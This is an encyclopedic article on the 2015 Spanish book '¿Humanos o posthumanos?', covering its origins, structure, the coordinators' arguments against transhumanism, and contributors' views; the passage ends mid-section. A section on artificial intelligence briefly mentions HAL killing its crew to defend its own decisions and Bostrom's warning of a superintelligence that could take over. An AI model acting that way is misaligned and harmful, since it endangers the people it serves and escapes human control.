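# "¿Humanos o posthumanos?" (2015), the book edited by Albert Cortina and Miquel-Àngel Serra

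## The book, its makers and its three parts

*¿Humanos o posthumanos? Singularidad tecnológica y mejoramiento humano* ("Humans or posthumans? Technological singularity and human enhancement") is a Spanish-language book about whether people should use technology to change human nature. Fragmenta Editorial, a Barcelona publisher, released it in March 2015. Albert Cortina, a lawyer and urban planner, and Miquel-Àngel Serra, a biologist, coordinated it. In September 2013 each published a short opinion article in *La Vanguardia*, a Barcelona daily, and 213 people responded on the newspaper's website over the next twelve months. The book reprints the two articles and all the responses, then adds a long list of questions for readers who want to continue the debate.

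### The terms

Most of the vocabulary in *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (2015) comes from transhumanism, a movement that the book's coordinators, Cortina and Serra, oppose. In the opening article, Cortina takes his definition of transhumanism from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By this definition, transhumanists believe there is a moral duty to improve the physical and cognitive capacities of the human species, and to use new technologies to remove the unwanted parts of the human condition: suffering, illness, ageing and even mortality.

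The word "transhumanism" is older than that programme. In an interview for Frontiere's *Albert Cortina & Transhumanismo* (2016), Cortina traced it to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in *New Bottles for New Wine* in 1957. Huxley wrote that the human species can transcend itself if it wishes, which is a much weaker claim than that it has a duty to. Auletta, Colagè and D'Ambrosio also leave out the duty in *A Critical Assessment of Transhumanism*, where they describe transhumanism as a young movement that promotes advanced technology as a way to improve human capabilities and overcome physical limits. Cortina prefers to include the duty. When he explained the movement in La Vanguardia's *Albert Cortina* (2015), he had an imaginary transhumanist insist that we are obliged to improve ourselves, our children and later generations.

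Human enhancement, *mejoramiento humano* in Spanish, usually means raising human capacities beyond health, as opposed to curing or repairing. Serra relies on this contrast in his article, where he welcomes regenerative medicine and worries about cyborgs with built-in chips. Auletta (2014), in *Human enhancement y auto-trascendencia humana*, defines enhancement more broadly, to include all the science and technology that serves to prolong life, regenerate tissues and organs, or increase physical and mental powers. Auletta therefore counts a regrown organ as enhancement, while Serra considers it ordinary good medicine. Because the definitions differ, two people who agree about every treatment could still disagree about "enhancement".

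The technologies are known as NBIC, for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Writers who use the acronym expect the four fields to converge, so that advances in one help the others and all four are eventually used in the same human body. Sources differ slightly on the last letter, which covers "neurocognitive" technologies in the account that El País (2016) printed and "knowledge" in Auletta's.

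In his article, Cortina defines a transhuman as a human being in the course of transformation, with some physical and mental capacities above the normal. He defines a posthuman as a partly natural, partly artificial being whose capacities exceed those of present humans so far that nobody could confuse the two. He later loosened the second definition, telling Frontiere that a posthuman might be a technological organism and that computer viruses might already be the first posthuman life. A computer virus hardly meets his 2013 definition, since it surpasses people in few capacities. At a dinner discussion in Girona, which Calzada and Busquets (2016) wrote up in *Resumen de la cena-tertúlia*, he conceded that we do not yet know what a posthuman would be.

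Cortina takes the last idea, the technological singularity, from Ray Kurzweil, an engineer at Google. It is a coming event in which artificial intelligence speeds up technical progress so much that society changes in ways no earlier human could understand or predict. In Cortina's summary, human intelligence then merges with technology, and the non-biological intelligence of posthumans prevails and spreads through the universe. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the definition of the singularity, under which no earlier human could predict what follows.

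The article dates the event only to "within some years". In an interview with Diari de Sant Cugat (2015), Cortina gave Kurzweil's forecast as five to twenty years for artificial intelligence to overtake all human intelligence combined. The diners in Girona heard 2045 to 2050, and Ellipse, a Barcelona science newsletter, gives 2049.

### From Poblet to the newspaper

The book began at the Cistercian monastery of Poblet in Catalonia, where Gennaro Auletta, of the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, taught an international workshop on human enhancement in June 2013. In their acknowledgements, Cortina and Serra thank Lluc Torcal, a physicist and then prior of the monastery, for his theological guidance at the workshop. Torcal and Auletta already knew each other's work, since Auletta's bibliography lists a 2011 book on which Torcal collaborated.

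According to Calzada and Busquets, Cortina, an urban planner, said he became involved because he was interested in smart cities, which use networks of data to manage themselves, and Torcal invited him to a seminar on smart cities, humanism and emerging technologies. He reasoned that anyone who wants cities for people needs to find out what is going to happen to the people. This background explains why his article on the singularity includes a paragraph on urban management.

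The date of the workshop is slightly uncertain. It is June in the book, in Cortina's *La Vanguardia* interview and in the Girona summary, but Cortina (2020), in an article also titled *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, put it in July. June has better and earlier support. Cortina may have been thinking of an environmental ethics seminar in Cáceres, dated July 2013 in the acknowledgements, but that is a guess.

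Auletta seems to have been more hopeful about enhancement than the two men who wrote about it after attending his workshop. In his 2014 article he urges philosophers and theologians to view these developments with confidence, and he expects material progress to prove in the end to be spiritual progress too. But he would start with regenerative medicine before anything as invasive as microchips, and he fears that political, military or commercial bodies could end up controlling people who ought to be gaining control of themselves. The article does not mention Poblet, so it is only a rough guide to what he taught there. He and Cortina are close on natural law, the doctrine that reason can find moral norms in the nature of things. The Von Hügel Institute, a Catholic research centre in Cambridge, announced a talk in which Auletta would argue that enhancement must meet the basic requirements of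 natural law, and Cortina bases his own limits on technology on it.

In September 2013 Cortina and Serra took the subject to a general readership through "Temas de debate", a section of *La Vanguardia* in which two experts respond to a question, as Ruiz (2015) explains in *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología*. Their contribution appeared on 29 September as a double page in the newspaper and on its website. In "Análisis: singularidad tecnológica", Cortina introduces the terms and ends by calling for limits. In "La clave: mejoramiento humano", Serra warns that enhancement endangers the species. (Ruiz mistakenly lists both titles under Cortina's name.) Although a newspaper debate normally includes someone from each side, both contributors were critics of transhumanism, and its defenders could respond only in the comments.

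The first comment, from an architect, is dated 1 October, and seven more followed the next day. Cortina recalled in the *La Vanguardia* interview that the early comments were brief and that longer texts came in over the twelve months that he and Serra kept the discussion open. They called it Debate 3.0, a suffix Cortina had already used for an article on "Urbanismo 3.0".

The two coordinators asked for order in the comment thread from the start, and Màrius Carol, the newspaper's director, credits them in the book with channelling the contributions. The book prints each comment with a number, a headline, a date, and the commenter's full name and occupation. García Cuadrado (2016), reviewing *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* for the theology journal *Scripta Theologica*, observed that the participants were educated people, mostly from Barcelona, and cautioned against mistaking the result for a referendum.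 Some of them evidently knew the coordinators, since the ninth commenter refers in passing to what "we" were saying about Hollywood last time.

### Inside the volume

The coordinators call the three parts "chapters", although they differ enormously in length.

| Pages | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Presentation | Màrius Carol |
| 11–14 | Introduction and acknowledgements | Cortina and Serra |
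| 17–22 | Part I, "¿Humanos o posthumanos?" | Cortina (from p. 17), Serra (from p. 21) |
| 23–474 | Part II, "Debate 3.0" | 213 participants |
| 475–510 | Part III, "¿Presente o futuro?" | Cortina and Serra |
| 511–518 | Bibliography | Cortina and Serra |
| from 519 | Alphabetical index of participants | |

Part II takes up 452 pages, about 86 per cent of the book. The two articles that prompted it take up five pages. Contributions average two pages, including photographs, but vary widely in length. The fifth comment is two sentences long, and the ninth is more than a page.

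Carol's presentation is mainly about the medium. He is pleased that a newspaper's website, which has to manage thousands of comments a day, could produce what he calls knowledge management. The coordinators open their introduction by declaring that human life evolves in accordance with a cosmic order and aspires to unite with the transcendent, and they immediately admit that this may strike a secular Western reader as somewhat provocative. They then demand that experts and powerful groups debate their plans for enhancement openly with the rest of society. The acknowledgements, which give an idea of the circle in which the project developed, include the night sky over Poblet as well as newspaper staff, the moral philosopher Victoria Camps, the abbot of Montserrat, and several other priests and monks.

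Ruiz counts 51 keywords in Part III, arranged alphabetically, with 250 questions distributed among them. The questions are numbered, so Serra could cite number 94 in his speech at the book's launch. The index of participants at the back gives the number and page of each person's contribution. It is more useful than most such indexes because the comments begin in order of date, which doesn't help a reader find a particular author or all the physicists.

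The book also contains 24 photographs by David Molina. The town council of Sant Cugat lent a pair of Google Glass computerised spectacles for one of them, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center let him photograph its MareNostrum supercomputer.

Sources differ on how many people wrote the book, mostly because they count different things. Part II contains 223 texts by 213 people, so at most ten participants contributed more than once. A blog post by Muñoz (2015), *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, gives the figure as 215. Salmerón's (2021) notice of a later printing, *La editorial Fragmenta reedita "¿Humanos o posthumanos?" y "El cerebro espiritual"*, also gives 215, then 213 a few paragraphs later. Neither explains the figure of 215, but it probably includes the 213 participants and the two coordinators.

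Sources also differ on the page count. García Cuadrado gives 525 pages, while Independent Publishers Group (2017), which listed the book for sale in the United States and Canada, gives 528. The ISBN is the same, and 528 is a multiple of sixteen, as expected for a book printed on folded sheets, so the higher count probably includes three unnumbered pages at the end.

### Printings, languages and royalties

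Fragmenta has printed the book at least three times. The first printing dates from March 2015, and the third reached bookshops in the first week of March 2021. Salmerón calls the 2021 version a third edition, but in the same notice Ignasi Moreta, the editor at Fragmenta, spoke of reprints and said that the book was not a new release. He thought other publishers would have let it go out of print by then. Nothing in the notice suggests that anyone revised the text. The American listing is dated August 2017, which seems to mark the start of distribution there rather than another printing.

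All of these are in Spanish. No Catalan edition has come to light, although much of the book's public life took place in Catalan. Serra gave his launch speech in Catalan, and in the text, *Presentació del llibre ¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (2015), he quotes his own article in Catalan but leaves the title in Spanish. The magazine *Valors* also kept the Spanish title in an interview, *Albert Cortina* (2015), and in the editorial of its May issue, *Plantejar debats de futur* (2015). *Diari de Sant Cugat* did the same, as did Catalunya Religió (2017) two years later in its report of a talk by Cortina. Journalists writing in Catalan would naturally have cited a Catalan edition if they had known of one, though the lack of any such citation does not prove that none exists. On present evidence, the Catalan material on the book consists of speeches, interviews and press notices. The copies on sale in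 North America were the Spanish edition with an English blurb, so the English title in Ellipse is not a sign of an English translation.

The authors gave their royalties to SOM Fundació Catalana Tutelar Aspanias, a foundation that supports people with intellectual disabilities. The colophon assigns only these royalties to the foundation, not all "the money raised", as *Diari de Sant Cugat* reported. Muñoz reports that Jordi Costa, the foundation's president, said the gift gave reason to think that people with intellectual disabilities were also meant to have a place in the new society that others were calling posthuman.

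## What Cortina and Serra argue

### Cortina: from the singularity to natural law

Cortina opens his article with Ray Kurzweil's forecast that the twenty-first century will free humanity from its "biological chains". Kurzweil expects computers to become so intelligent that nobody can tell them from people. He also expects implants to give people new physical and mental abilities and let them act together with machines, until the line between the two blurs. Cortina reports all this in the future tense and raises no objection for three paragraphs, so he could be mistaken for a supporter. In the fourth, he calls transhumanism an ideology and puts quotation marks around the "improvement" of the species. He says its adherents include NBIC scientists, philosophers, financiers and politicians, but he names only Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom.

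He then applies the same thinking to cities, which is unusual for a critic of transhumanism. In a smart city, he argues, technology separates the city's information from its physical surroundings and feeds it into an external operating system, which allows more intelligent management. This resembles the transhumanist hope of copying a mind from a brain into a computer, although he does not make the comparison.

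Cortina then moves from cities to government. He asks whether the coming years will bring a democratic "noocracy", literally rule by mind, in which people pool their intelligence, human consciousness synchronises across the globe and power spreads horizontally. The alternative he describes is "cybernetic totalitarianism", with the internet as the "Superbrain of Gaia". His subtitle also mentions the "noosphere", which he explained to the magazine *Ethic* in July 2015. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that the Earth passes from lifeless matter to life, then to technology, and finally to a sphere of pure intelligence. Cortina said he still found the theory interesting, even though scientists and theologians had refuted it.

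The democratic noocracy is less attractive than he makes it sound, because a synchronised global consciousness would leave little room for individual freedom, which is central to his own humanism. He seems to have become warier of the idea, since in his March 2015 *La Vanguardia* interview he describes noocracy as something that might replace democracy.

His answer is a humanism open to transcendence and based on the freedom and dignity of the person. He believes that love and altruism are the key mechanisms of human evolution, which is heading towards "the Spirit". Within days, the geographer Jaume Busquets objected in the eighth comment of the online debate that hatred and selfishness are also part of our natural design.

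In the last paragraph, Cortina and Serra argue for limits on technology. They hold that the cosmos is rational and that people can understand its rationality through natural law. In their view, natural law is the foundation of both legislation and a universal ethics, and people can use it to identify the common good in each situation. With its help, conscience, moral principles and an "advanced and just" democracy can set limits that technology must never cross, so that a few posthumans do not rule everyone else.

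Cortina gives no example of such a limit and does not explain what should happen if a majority votes for enhancement. Natural law is supposed to hold whatever people vote for, so it could override their decision. The word "just" may be meant to cover this case, since a democracy that chose wrongly would not count as a just one. But then the limits depend on natural law, and Cortina gives readers who doubt that it exists no other reason to accept them.

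### The definition credited to Bostrom

Cortina's case against transhumanism depends partly on the claim that its followers believe in a moral duty to enhance the species. He puts Bostrom's supposed definition in quotation marks, but the article gives no source for it.

Bostrom's formal definition in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) is milder. It describes transhumanism as the view that it is possible and desirable to use reason and technology to make human life fundamentally better. A second clause adds the study of the promises and dangers of these technologies. Neither clause makes enhancement a duty. Someone can think a university education desirable without thinking that people who lack a degree have failed morally, and Bostrom likewise wants a world that respects the choice to remain unenhanced.

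Bostrom does use the language of obligation elsewhere. In the FAQ he writes that one can argue for a "moral responsibility" of parents to use safe and effective genetic methods for their children's health, but he would leave the matter to their conscience rather than the law. The "moral duty" he says transhumanists recognise is to reduce existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, comes closest to Cortina's version when he calls technological enhancement "a means that we ought to pursue", but even there he is recommending a project to humanity. He advises against legally requiring any genetic enhancement in the foreseeable future, except perhaps in extreme cases.

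Cortina probably got his wording through Elena Postigo, a Spanish bioethicist whom he and Serra thank in the book for her work on transhumanism. Postigo Solana (2009) gives the same definition in Italian, almost word for word, in *Transumanesimo e postumano*. She attributes it to a seminar Bostrom gave at Yale on 26 June 2003, and he may well have said it there. Cortina's distinction between transhumans and posthumans also closely matches hers, but he leaves out her figures, such as a life expectancy of more than 500 years for a posthuman. The transhumanist declaration she reproduces a page later refers to a moral *right* to enhancement for those who want it.

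A right would not remove all the pressure to improve. Cortina told *Ethic* that anyone unwilling to improve will be left behind, much as someone who speaks one language is now at a disadvantage among people who speak several. This objection is stronger than the one based on a duty, because it holds even if every transhumanist respects people's choice to refuse.

### Serra: freedom, happiness and the species

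Serra writes as a biologist, and his article is shorter and more concrete. He begins with Albert Camus's remark that man is the only creature who refuses to be what he is. Serra thinks this restlessness explains the success of *Homo sapiens*, so he cannot object to the wish for improvement itself, but he does object to several things transhumanists might do with it.

His first worry is freedom. Chips could let people communicate mentally with each other and with supercomputers, and changes to the brain or behaviour could affect how a person deliberates. That person may then no longer choose freely, even if they freely chose the implant. He then asks whether it would be fair for a few people, probably the richest, to be enhanced while the majority were not. He draws on the films *Gattaca*, *The Island* and *Elysium* to describe the result, a totalitarian society in which the enhanced dominate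 and despise ordinary humans. He believes enhancement would, in the long run, bring about "the disappearance of what we are now", and he notes that bioethical codes prohibit germline modification to avoid this.

At the book's launch in Barcelona on 23 March 2015, Serra added an argument about happiness. He quoted the philosopher Norbert Bilbeny, who had written in *La Vanguardia* three days earlier that the aspiration to be happy compensates us for being mortal. Transhumanists want immortality, so Serra asked what compensation immortals would need. He suspected their happiness would be a mirage, like Dorian Gray's.

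This does not follow, because even if happiness compensates for death, people who do not die could still enjoy it without needing the compensation. Bilbeny had also said that being happy consists in desiring, being aware of the desire and enjoying it, which an immortal could presumably do. The aim is also more modest than Serra made it sound. Bostrom holds in the FAQ that death should be voluntary, and he concedes that living forever may be physically impossible because the matter and energy within reach are finite. Cortina was more cautious than Serra. When *Ethic* asked him whether transhumans would be happier, he laughed and said he wished he could guarantee it.

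Serra's other new point drew on four recommendations of caution that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and eighteen other scientists had made in the journal *Science* the previous Thursday. Serra cited them to show how much responsibility comes with the power to direct genetic evolution, and they do support him on that. But his case requires germline modification to be wrong in itself. The recommendations do not settle that, because caution about a technique is compatible with using it later.

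### Would the species disappear?

The slide from enhancing some people to losing the species involves several steps that Serra runs together. Some people would have to acquire changes that their children inherit. The enhanced would then have to remain separate from everyone else, and finally replace or absorb them. Most of his examples fail at the outset. A chip or a drug does not pass to the next generation, so the child of a cyborg would start life as an ordinary human. Only germline changes could alter the species directly, which is presumably why he puts so much weight on the ban. (The non-biological minds in Cortina's article are a different danger, since machines could displace people without changing anyone's genes.)

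"Disappearance" also covers two very different outcomes. Posthumans might subjugate ordinary humans, as in *Elysium*. Or parents might choose small changes over many generations until their descendants no longer belonged to our species, which could happen without anyone suffering. Serra needs a separate argument that the second outcome would be a loss, and his appeal to dignity is the closest he comes to giving one.

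In the FAQ, Bostrom answers the fear of subjugation. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the unmodified, rather than a clean split into two species. Modern societies already contain people of very unequal abilities, and laws and institutions protect the weaker ones. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. He also doubts that germline enhancement will ever have much effect on the world, because it would need at least forty or fifty years and other methods would overtake it.

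The comparison with height is weaker than it looks, because tall people are no better than short people at planning or forming alliances, whereas greater intelligence might help with both. Bostrom partly concedes this when he discusses a being so enhanced that it could take over the planet alone or with a few others. In that case he no longer relies on institutions and requires the being's makers to ensure beforehand that it has humane inclinations.

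Serra asks whether we want to "go on being men, with our inalienable dignity". If dignity is inalienable, though, no implant or other enhancement could take it away. Serra must mean either that posthumans would lack dignity from the start or that they would fail to respect ours. Bostrom rejects the first possibility. He thinks that moral status does not depend on species and that posthuman persons could have "at least" the status that humans have now. He also says that being humane matters more than being human.

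The words "at least" will not reassure a critic, because Bostrom allows that moral status may come in degrees and may depend on several criteria, including the capacity for autonomous moral choice. If that capacity can grow, posthumans might claim a higher moral status than ours. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, and he insists that existing people are not disposable, but his reply does not resolve Serra's worry about how the enhanced would treat everyone else.

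### Cure, enhancement and the limits actually named

In his launch speech, Serra approved of improvements for people who are weak, for example because of illness, and rejected "unnecessary" improvements that would make us posthuman. This distinction is hard to apply because the boundary moves. Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, observes that in the eighteenth century, smallpox inoculation or oranges against scurvy could have looked as much like enhancements of normal capacities as like cures. Inoculation makes a healthy body more resistant than it naturally is, yet hardly anyone who accepts the distinction would call it an unnecessary improvement.

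The same device can also count as therapy or enhancement, depending on who uses it. In an interview for El Mundo's *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015), Serra listed bionic limbs, printed organs and contact lenses that measure glucose as solutions to health problems, and said it was easy to imagine healthy people adopting such implants to gain extra abilities. In the same interview, Cortina proposed rethinking the concept of health. For healthy people, he would decide case by case, according to precaution and prudence, whether a new capacity "perfects the human project". This is more workable than a general ban, but it gives up the idea of a fixed line. In a joint article of January 2016, however, the two again defined enhancement by contrasting curing the sick with boosting the healthy.

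Bostrom instead separates enhancements that are good for a person whatever other people have, such as better health or clearer thinking, from those that mainly help a person compete, such as height. He would encourage the first kind and play down the second, whose benefit comes from putting rivals at a disadvantage. He and Serra could therefore agree about the superathletes in Serra's article, who outrun Usain Bolt, but would still disagree about a safe memory drug.

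Cortina and Serra name very few limits, although the book is much concerned with them. Cortina calls some limits "uncrossable" but does not specify them. The only clear limit in the two articles is the ban on germline modification, and Serra does not say which codes contain it. He added another condition in *El Mundo*, where he said that any merger with the internet must leave people's capacity to deliberate intact, so that they can decide freely.

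Natural law could in principle supply the contents. Bostrom argues that we cannot tell whether something is good by asking whether it is natural, since polio and starvation are natural. A defender of natural law can accept that, because the doctrine is about the ends that reason finds in human nature, not everything that occurs naturally. Postigo Solana complains, with some justification, that transhumanists dismiss this tradition, including Aristotle and Aquinas, without engaging with it. But its defenders still have to show how a particular prohibition follows from those ends, and Cortina's article does not attempt this for any technology.

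### Who would benefit

The coordinators and Bostrom agree most closely on inequality. Serra said at the launch that, according to Oxfam Intermón, the richest 1 per cent would own more than everyone else combined by 2016. He wanted science and technology to help reverse this before anyone became posthuman, and he feared oligarchies that were more economic than political. Bostrom expects the greatest advantages to go first to people with money and skills, and warns in *Human Genetic Enhancements* that wider social inequality is a risk to take very seriously.

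They disagree about the remedy. Bostrom expects prices to fall, as they did for vaccines and penicillin. If they do not fall fast enough, he would use progressive taxation and have the state subsidise basic enhancements for children whose parents cannot afford them, as it does with schooling. He thinks a ban would be a mistake because every day of delay prolongs suffering that genetic technology could prevent, so those who want a ban bear the burden of proof.

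This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the rich would get enhancements first, but it is less convincing against the worry about domination. Subsidies depend on political decisions, and if early users gained a lasting advantage in intelligence and wealth, they would have more influence over those decisions than anyone else. Penicillin did not give its first patients that kind of power. Whether cognitive enhancement would do so depends on how large and how quick its effect was, and neither side estimates this.

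Cortina's position moved towards Bostrom's after the article. He told *Ethic* that the dilemma was whether society could steer transhumanism to correct inequalities or would end up as in *Elysium*. He described himself as a techno-optimist "within posthumanism" and said we should not slow this stage of evolution. That makes him hard to place on the scale in Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), which runs from transhumanism to bioconservatism. Bostrom uses the latter term for general opposition to enhancement, which he associates with writers such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. Serra is much closer to the bioconservative end.

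### The questions in Part III

In the third part of the book, Cortina and Serra mostly ask questions rather than argue. Ruiz reports that the questions are grouped under keywords and meant for use in schools, laboratories, professional associations, religious groups, companies and governments. In their introduction, Cortina and Serra urge readers to think about these matters while "we still have a certain lucidity".

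The examples in Ellipse range from designing human genomes at will to taking drugs or wearing devices that raise mental capacity. At the launch, Serra read out question 94, which is about whether the human being is "for the first time in history, capable of 'directing' its own genetic evolution". The question describes evolution until now as in the hands of chance, as some believe, or of Providence, as others do. This wording is fair to both groups. But the question covers only whether we have the power, not who "we" are, even though a few laboratories or wealthy parents could direct evolution without humanity having decided anything.

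Cortina reproduced ten summary questions in 2020. They fall into five groups:

| Subject | What the questions ask |
|---|---|
| Human improvement (1, 2) | What it means to evolve as human beings and to perfect all our capacities together |
| Technology and new beings (3, 4, 5) | How to relate to emerging technologies, whether humans, transhumans and posthumans could live in harmony, and how to approach the singularity ethically |
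| Responsibility (6, 7) | What we owe to humanity, other living things and the Earth, and what it means for believers to care for Creation |
| Society (8, 9) | How to build an advanced humanism, and how to strengthen citizenship and good government through intelligent cities and landscapes |
| Spirituality (10) | What idea of spirituality and transcendence is taking shape this century |

Some of these questions are more open than others. Question 8 asks how to build a humanism "open to transcendence" that fits authentic human nature, so a reader must accept most of Cortina's position before answering. Question 4 is more open, though Cortina had partly answered it in March 2015, when he told Valors that prehumans, humans and transhumans were already living side by side. None of the ten asks whether a competent adult should be free to accept an enhancement that harms nobody else, which is where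 a transhumanist would probably start.

### What they said about artificial intelligence

In Cortina's 2013 article, artificial intelligence drives the singularity, but the danger he names at the end is rule by posthumans. He discussed machines more directly in the *La Vanguardia* interview, where he called the spread of artificial intelligence unstoppable and exponential and urged readers to heed the warnings of Stephen Hawking, Bill Joy and Elon Musk. He also recommended a January 2015 open letter on the risks, promoted by the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which he said 5,000 experts had signed. He said the threats might one day be real, so people should work now to prevent them.

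By July Cortina was putting more emphasis on politics. He told *Ethic* that artificial intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on its use. He said the risk to the species would always exist, and its size would depend on whether societies allowed inequality to grow. This covers misuse well enough, but not a system that pursues harmful goals of its own. Cortina had just been discussing such a system, the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew to defend its own decisions. He said that we shall have to negotiate with such intelligences.

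Serra came closer to a technical proposal in November 2015, when he spoke to El Mundo about "friendly" artificial intelligence, designed to be intrinsically humane and to obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The laws are a poor model, since many of Asimov's stories are about how they go wrong. Serra also listed Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen among the supporters of friendly AI, which is odd because Allen was better known for arguing that the singularity was not near.

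Bostrom had set out much of this in the FAQ twelve years earlier, in darker terms. He wrote that a superintelligence with goals indifferent or hostile to human welfare could cause our extinction, and that one built to serve a single person or a small group would also be an existential catastrophe. The second case is close to the domination that Cortina feared. Bostrom thought it unduly optimistic to put the combined chance of all existential disasters before posthumanity below 20 per cent. Cortina and Serra were warning readers against a movement whose best-known philosopher shared their alarm and had described the danger in more detail. He also thought superintelligence worth promoting, however, because it could reduce other risks.

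Cortina and Serra (2016), in *Humanidad Infinita*, a collection based on a summer course they directed in Santander, included contributors who disagreed about whether the singularity would come. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Spain, doubted that it would and favoured limits on the research. The engineer Eduardo Fernández was convinced that it would, and that good and bad artificial intelligences would exist side by side. Cortina and Serra did not take a side in their epilogue, but they called the prospect of "strong" artificial intelligence worrying for later generations even if it was still distant. They asked for a broad public debate whether or not transhumanists' hopes proved illusory.

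## What the 213 contributors wrote

### Who took part

Ruiz lists architects, biologists, philosophers, physicists, geologists, lawyers, nurses, artists and engineers among the contributors. Many wrote as members of a faith, and she found Buddhists, Catholics, Jews, Muslims, Sufis and Bahá'ís as well as non-believers. Most participants are from Barcelona, and the best-known of the others is Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, who was in charge of culture at the Vatican.

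In his *La Vanguardia* interview, Cortina described all 213 contributors as widely recognised in their fields. Màrius Carol makes the safer claim, in the book's presentation, that most of them are. The first nine commenters include an interior designer, a doctoral student and a man who gives his occupation as "BioPoetah". Three of the nine worked in architecture, planning or landscape, which is Cortina's own field, and none worked in genetics or artificial intelligence.

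The coordinators knew a good number of the participants. The philosopher Victoria Camps, the monk and physicist Lluc Torcal, the Jesuit Xavier Melloni, the abbot of Montserrat Josep M. Soler and the environmental scientist Josep M. Mallarach appear in both the acknowledgements and the debate. The ninth commenter mentions suggested links, including one to a talk at the European Parliament by María Pilar Núñez, apparently the gynaecologist among the contributors. Carol praises the participants for "a vision in common", although they were taking part in a debate.

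García Cuadrado was right to warn that the book is not a referendum. It can show which arguments educated people in Barcelona had ready in 2013 and 2014, but not how common those arguments were among the wider public. It is especially poor evidence about missing arguments, because the people who would have made them may never have heard of the debate.

Fragmenta's free sample includes the first nine comments in full. Many of the later ones circulate only as extracts that Cortina chose, first for a summer-school lecture, Cortina (2015), *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica*, and then for his 2020 article. The two selections together quote 25 contributors, seven of whom are priests or monks. In the 2020 article, Cortina joined the extracts with his own linking phrases, so they read as one continuous case for his advanced humanism. An argument that looks thin in an extract may well be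 more developed in the book.

According to the page numbers in the lecture, the first 124 comments average a little over one page each, and the remaining 99 average about three.

### Present needs and unequal access

The second commenter, the occupational therapist Salvador Simó, argued most bluntly for putting present needs first. Before aspiring to live forever, he wrote, we should prevent the deaths of our fellow human beings, 50,000 of whom die every day while we look on with indifference. He gave no source for the figure. He also expected the owners of capital to control enhancement undemocratically, because he thought new technologies had not become democratic, apart from the use of social networks.

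Ricard Solé, a physicist and biologist, made the point more subtly, using the transhumanists' own word against them. He thought that a world with properly developed and guaranteed education would probably already be "posthuman", whereas ours, where thousands of children lose their potential every day for lack of a school or enough food, is sadly "prehuman".

One reply is that technology will itself supply the schools. Cortina quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the writer Steven Kotler, who expected new technologies to give everyone, within a generation, goods and services once reserved for the rich. Diamandis hopes for a world that includes personalised education. But the children Solé describes need teachers and meals, which already exist. Solé's argument is a good one about priorities, but it is not an objection to enhancement itself. A country that already had good schools could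 accept everything he says and still fund research on memory.

Francisco Martín Ruiz, who worked for an Islamic cultural foundation, was troubled that part of the world's population is occupied with survival while another part enters a transhumanist age. He also described a cause of inequality that is missing from most versions of the argument, which is that a microchip might one day need a material so scarce that not everyone could have a chip, whereas "there are now mobile phones for everyone".

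That remark anticipates the standard optimistic reply by two years. Fanjul (2015), in an article about the book for the magazine *BuenaVida*, reports that Ray Kurzweil points to the internet and mobile phones, which have reached even the least developed countries, as evidence that enhancement need not remain limited to an elite. Like Bostrom's comparison with penicillin, this argument works for products whose price falls. It fails if a necessary raw material is scarce, but that shortage is hypothetical, and Martín Ruiz names no such material. In two sentences, the architect Manel Larrosa predicted that humanity would split into an extension that might be bodiless and galactic and a wretched remainder on Earth.

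The physicist David Jou thought the promises of technology might now dull our sense of responsibility. He compared them to religion's promise of a happy eternity, which critics once said distracted people from injustice like an opium.

Unlike religious promises, many technological ones come with dates, so people can check them. Cortina describes the timetable of Avatar 2045, a project of the Russian magnate Dmitry Itskov. It promised that by 2020 people would have affordable androids they could control with their brains, and that by 2025 there would be a system to keep a human brain alive inside a robot, but neither arrived. The transhumanist José Luis Cordeiro told Fanjul that artificial intelligence would match human intelligence in less than twenty years, and that forecast looks far more plausible now than it did in 2015. Jou's point still holds either way, because a promise can distract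 people from their duties even if it comes true.

### Tools that go inward

Jaume Busquets, a geographer, gave the most useful historical account among the early comments. He wrote that people have extended their bodies with tools since the first crude implements. Until now these extensions were outside the body, but people now also put them inside it, even in the brain. He concluded that "we are redesigning ourselves" and have to protect ourselves from ourselves.

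It is debatable whether the direction matters. People have had pacemakers inside them for decades without causing much worry, and a phone can change how its owner thinks from outside the body. But a brain implant makes it harder for a person to stop using the device and gives its maker more direct access to them. Busquets himself accepted that the development might be one more stage in human evolution.

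Conxita Salavert, a pharmacist, judged cybernetic implants by their purpose. She found them "perfect" as long as they help people stand who cannot, or give people who cannot run their own lives enough intelligence to do so. An implant that raised the intelligence of someone with a lifelong intellectual disability would not restore anything that person had lost, so her standard is independence rather than health. This avoids some of the trouble that Serra has in separating a cure from an enhancement. However, someone else might have to consent on behalf of the person receiving the implant, and Salavert does not explain why a benefit worth having for people who lack independence is not worth having for those who already have it.

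Among the contributors Cortina quoted in 2020, the physician Pere N. Barri was the most supportive of research. He thought science "must never stop", but that society needs controls so that the effort benefits everyone and does not create new inequalities. Barri was defending science in general, so a person could agree with him and still oppose every enhancement of healthy people.

Torcal objected to how transhumanists try to improve human beings. He argued that a person has bodily, psychological, spiritual and social dimensions, and that improvement means bringing them into harmony. A technology that strengthens only one of them cannot, in his view, integrate the person. He accepted the desire to progress, which he traced to an unlimited human capacity for growth, but wanted enhancement to strengthen what is human instead of going beyond it.

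But many ordinary improvements start with a single ability. Reading lessons train one skill, and whether it enriches the rest of a child's life depends on how the child uses it. Torcal nearly conceded this in a second comment, where he supported developing technology "that we are capable of integrating in all our vital dimensions". A memory drug might pass that test for one person and fail it for another. It makes sense to ask a patient about this, but the test would be hard to write into a law.

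### Death and transcendence

Camps accepted that ageing brings deterioration and suffering, but argued that knowing we have to die shapes how we live and makes our lives human, so trying to change this would end the human condition. She also doubted that living longer would increase well-being.

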